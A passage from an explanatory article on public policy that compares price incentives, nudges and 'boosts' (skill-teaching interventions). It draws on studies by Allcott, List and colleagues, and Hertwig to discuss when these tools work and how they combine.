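- Home energy reports cut electricity use by about 2 per cent in Allcott's trial of 600,000 households. Dividing by 0.45 gives a price rise of 4 per cent instead of 11.
- Text messages to Walmart customers raised flu vaccination from about 29 to 31 per cent, an increase of 7 per cent. Dividing by 0.33 gives a price cut of 21 per cent instead of 104.

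The vaccine figures are the least certain because they rest on only nine price estimates, compared with 560 for alcohol. The same formula implies that the best subsidy for a $41 flu shot is about $196, so the government would give the shot away and pay each person $155 to have it. In the model, this raises vaccination from 39 per cent of people to nearly everyone, which is hard to believe because some people object to vaccines.

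These problems mostly weaken the case for nudges, so they don't undermine the conclusion that prices can do more good in total. But the study doesn't cover bans, product standards or public pensions, which Chater and Loewenstein also want.

### Boosts

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed boosts as another alternative to nudges in 2017. A nudge changes the situation in which people choose, so it usually stops working when the designer removes it. A boost teaches people a skill, which they can use in situations no designer has arranged and for purposes they choose themselves. For example, an employer can teach staff to compare pension charges without knowing how much each of them should save.

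Boosts require more effort from people than nudges do, because employees must engage with a lesson for it to work, while a default works even if they ignore it. Boosts are therefore a poor remedy for forgetfulness or lack of time, and a better one for problems that people care about but don't understand.

The lessons that taught gynaecologists and South Korean medical students to turn probabilities into counts are good evidence that boosts can work, and the students still did fairly well a month later. But both studies measured answers to test questions, and someone who learns to read a medical test result may still make the same treatment decisions as before. Doctors and medical students also have more reason to learn this skill than most people.

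Chater and Loewenstein doubt that boosts would make much difference to problems such as obesity or climate change. They cite researchers who argue that lessons aimed at a particular behaviour almost never change it. But they value general education because they expect educated voters to support wiser policies.

Hertwig argues that people need boosts where the law is slow or politically blocked, not as a replacement for taxes and rules. An online platform can change its algorithm overnight, while a new regulation takes years, and very few countries were willing to make Covid-19 vaccination compulsory. He also points out that a boost can be part of the system, as compulsory schooling is.

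### When do the tools work together?

Policies complement each other when they remove different obstacles. Suppose 100 people have not had a flu shot. Thirty can't afford it, 30 could afford it but forget, 20 both forget and can't afford it, and 20 don't want it. Making the shot free alone gets 30 people vaccinated, and a reminder alone also gets 30. Together they get 80, because the 20 who face both obstacles need both policies. Harford recommends this combination.

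A second policy adds less when it influences the same people as the first. List and colleagues found only 21 cases in which researchers had tested a price change and a nudge on the same group. For electricity, groups that responded more to prices also responded more to nudges. List and colleagues calculate that adding a nudge to the best electricity tax raises the total gain only from $744 to $746.

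A nudge can even do harm where a tax is already set at the right level. The average American cigarette tax is $3.01 a packet, almost exactly the $3.00 that List and colleagues consider best. They estimate that another nudge would make people smoke less than is good for them overall and would reduce tax revenue. That conclusion depends on nudges correcting mistakes completely. If smokers' mistakes cost them closer to $13 a packet, today's tax is far too low and a nudge could still do a lot of good.

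In practice, few governments set taxes at the level economists recommend. List and colleagues found that current American policy on electricity, water and alcohol is so weak that it does hardly more good than no policy. Harford suggests that an agency short of money should look for cheap nudges, while a prime minister short of time or political support should concentrate on a few major reforms and leave the nudges to officials.
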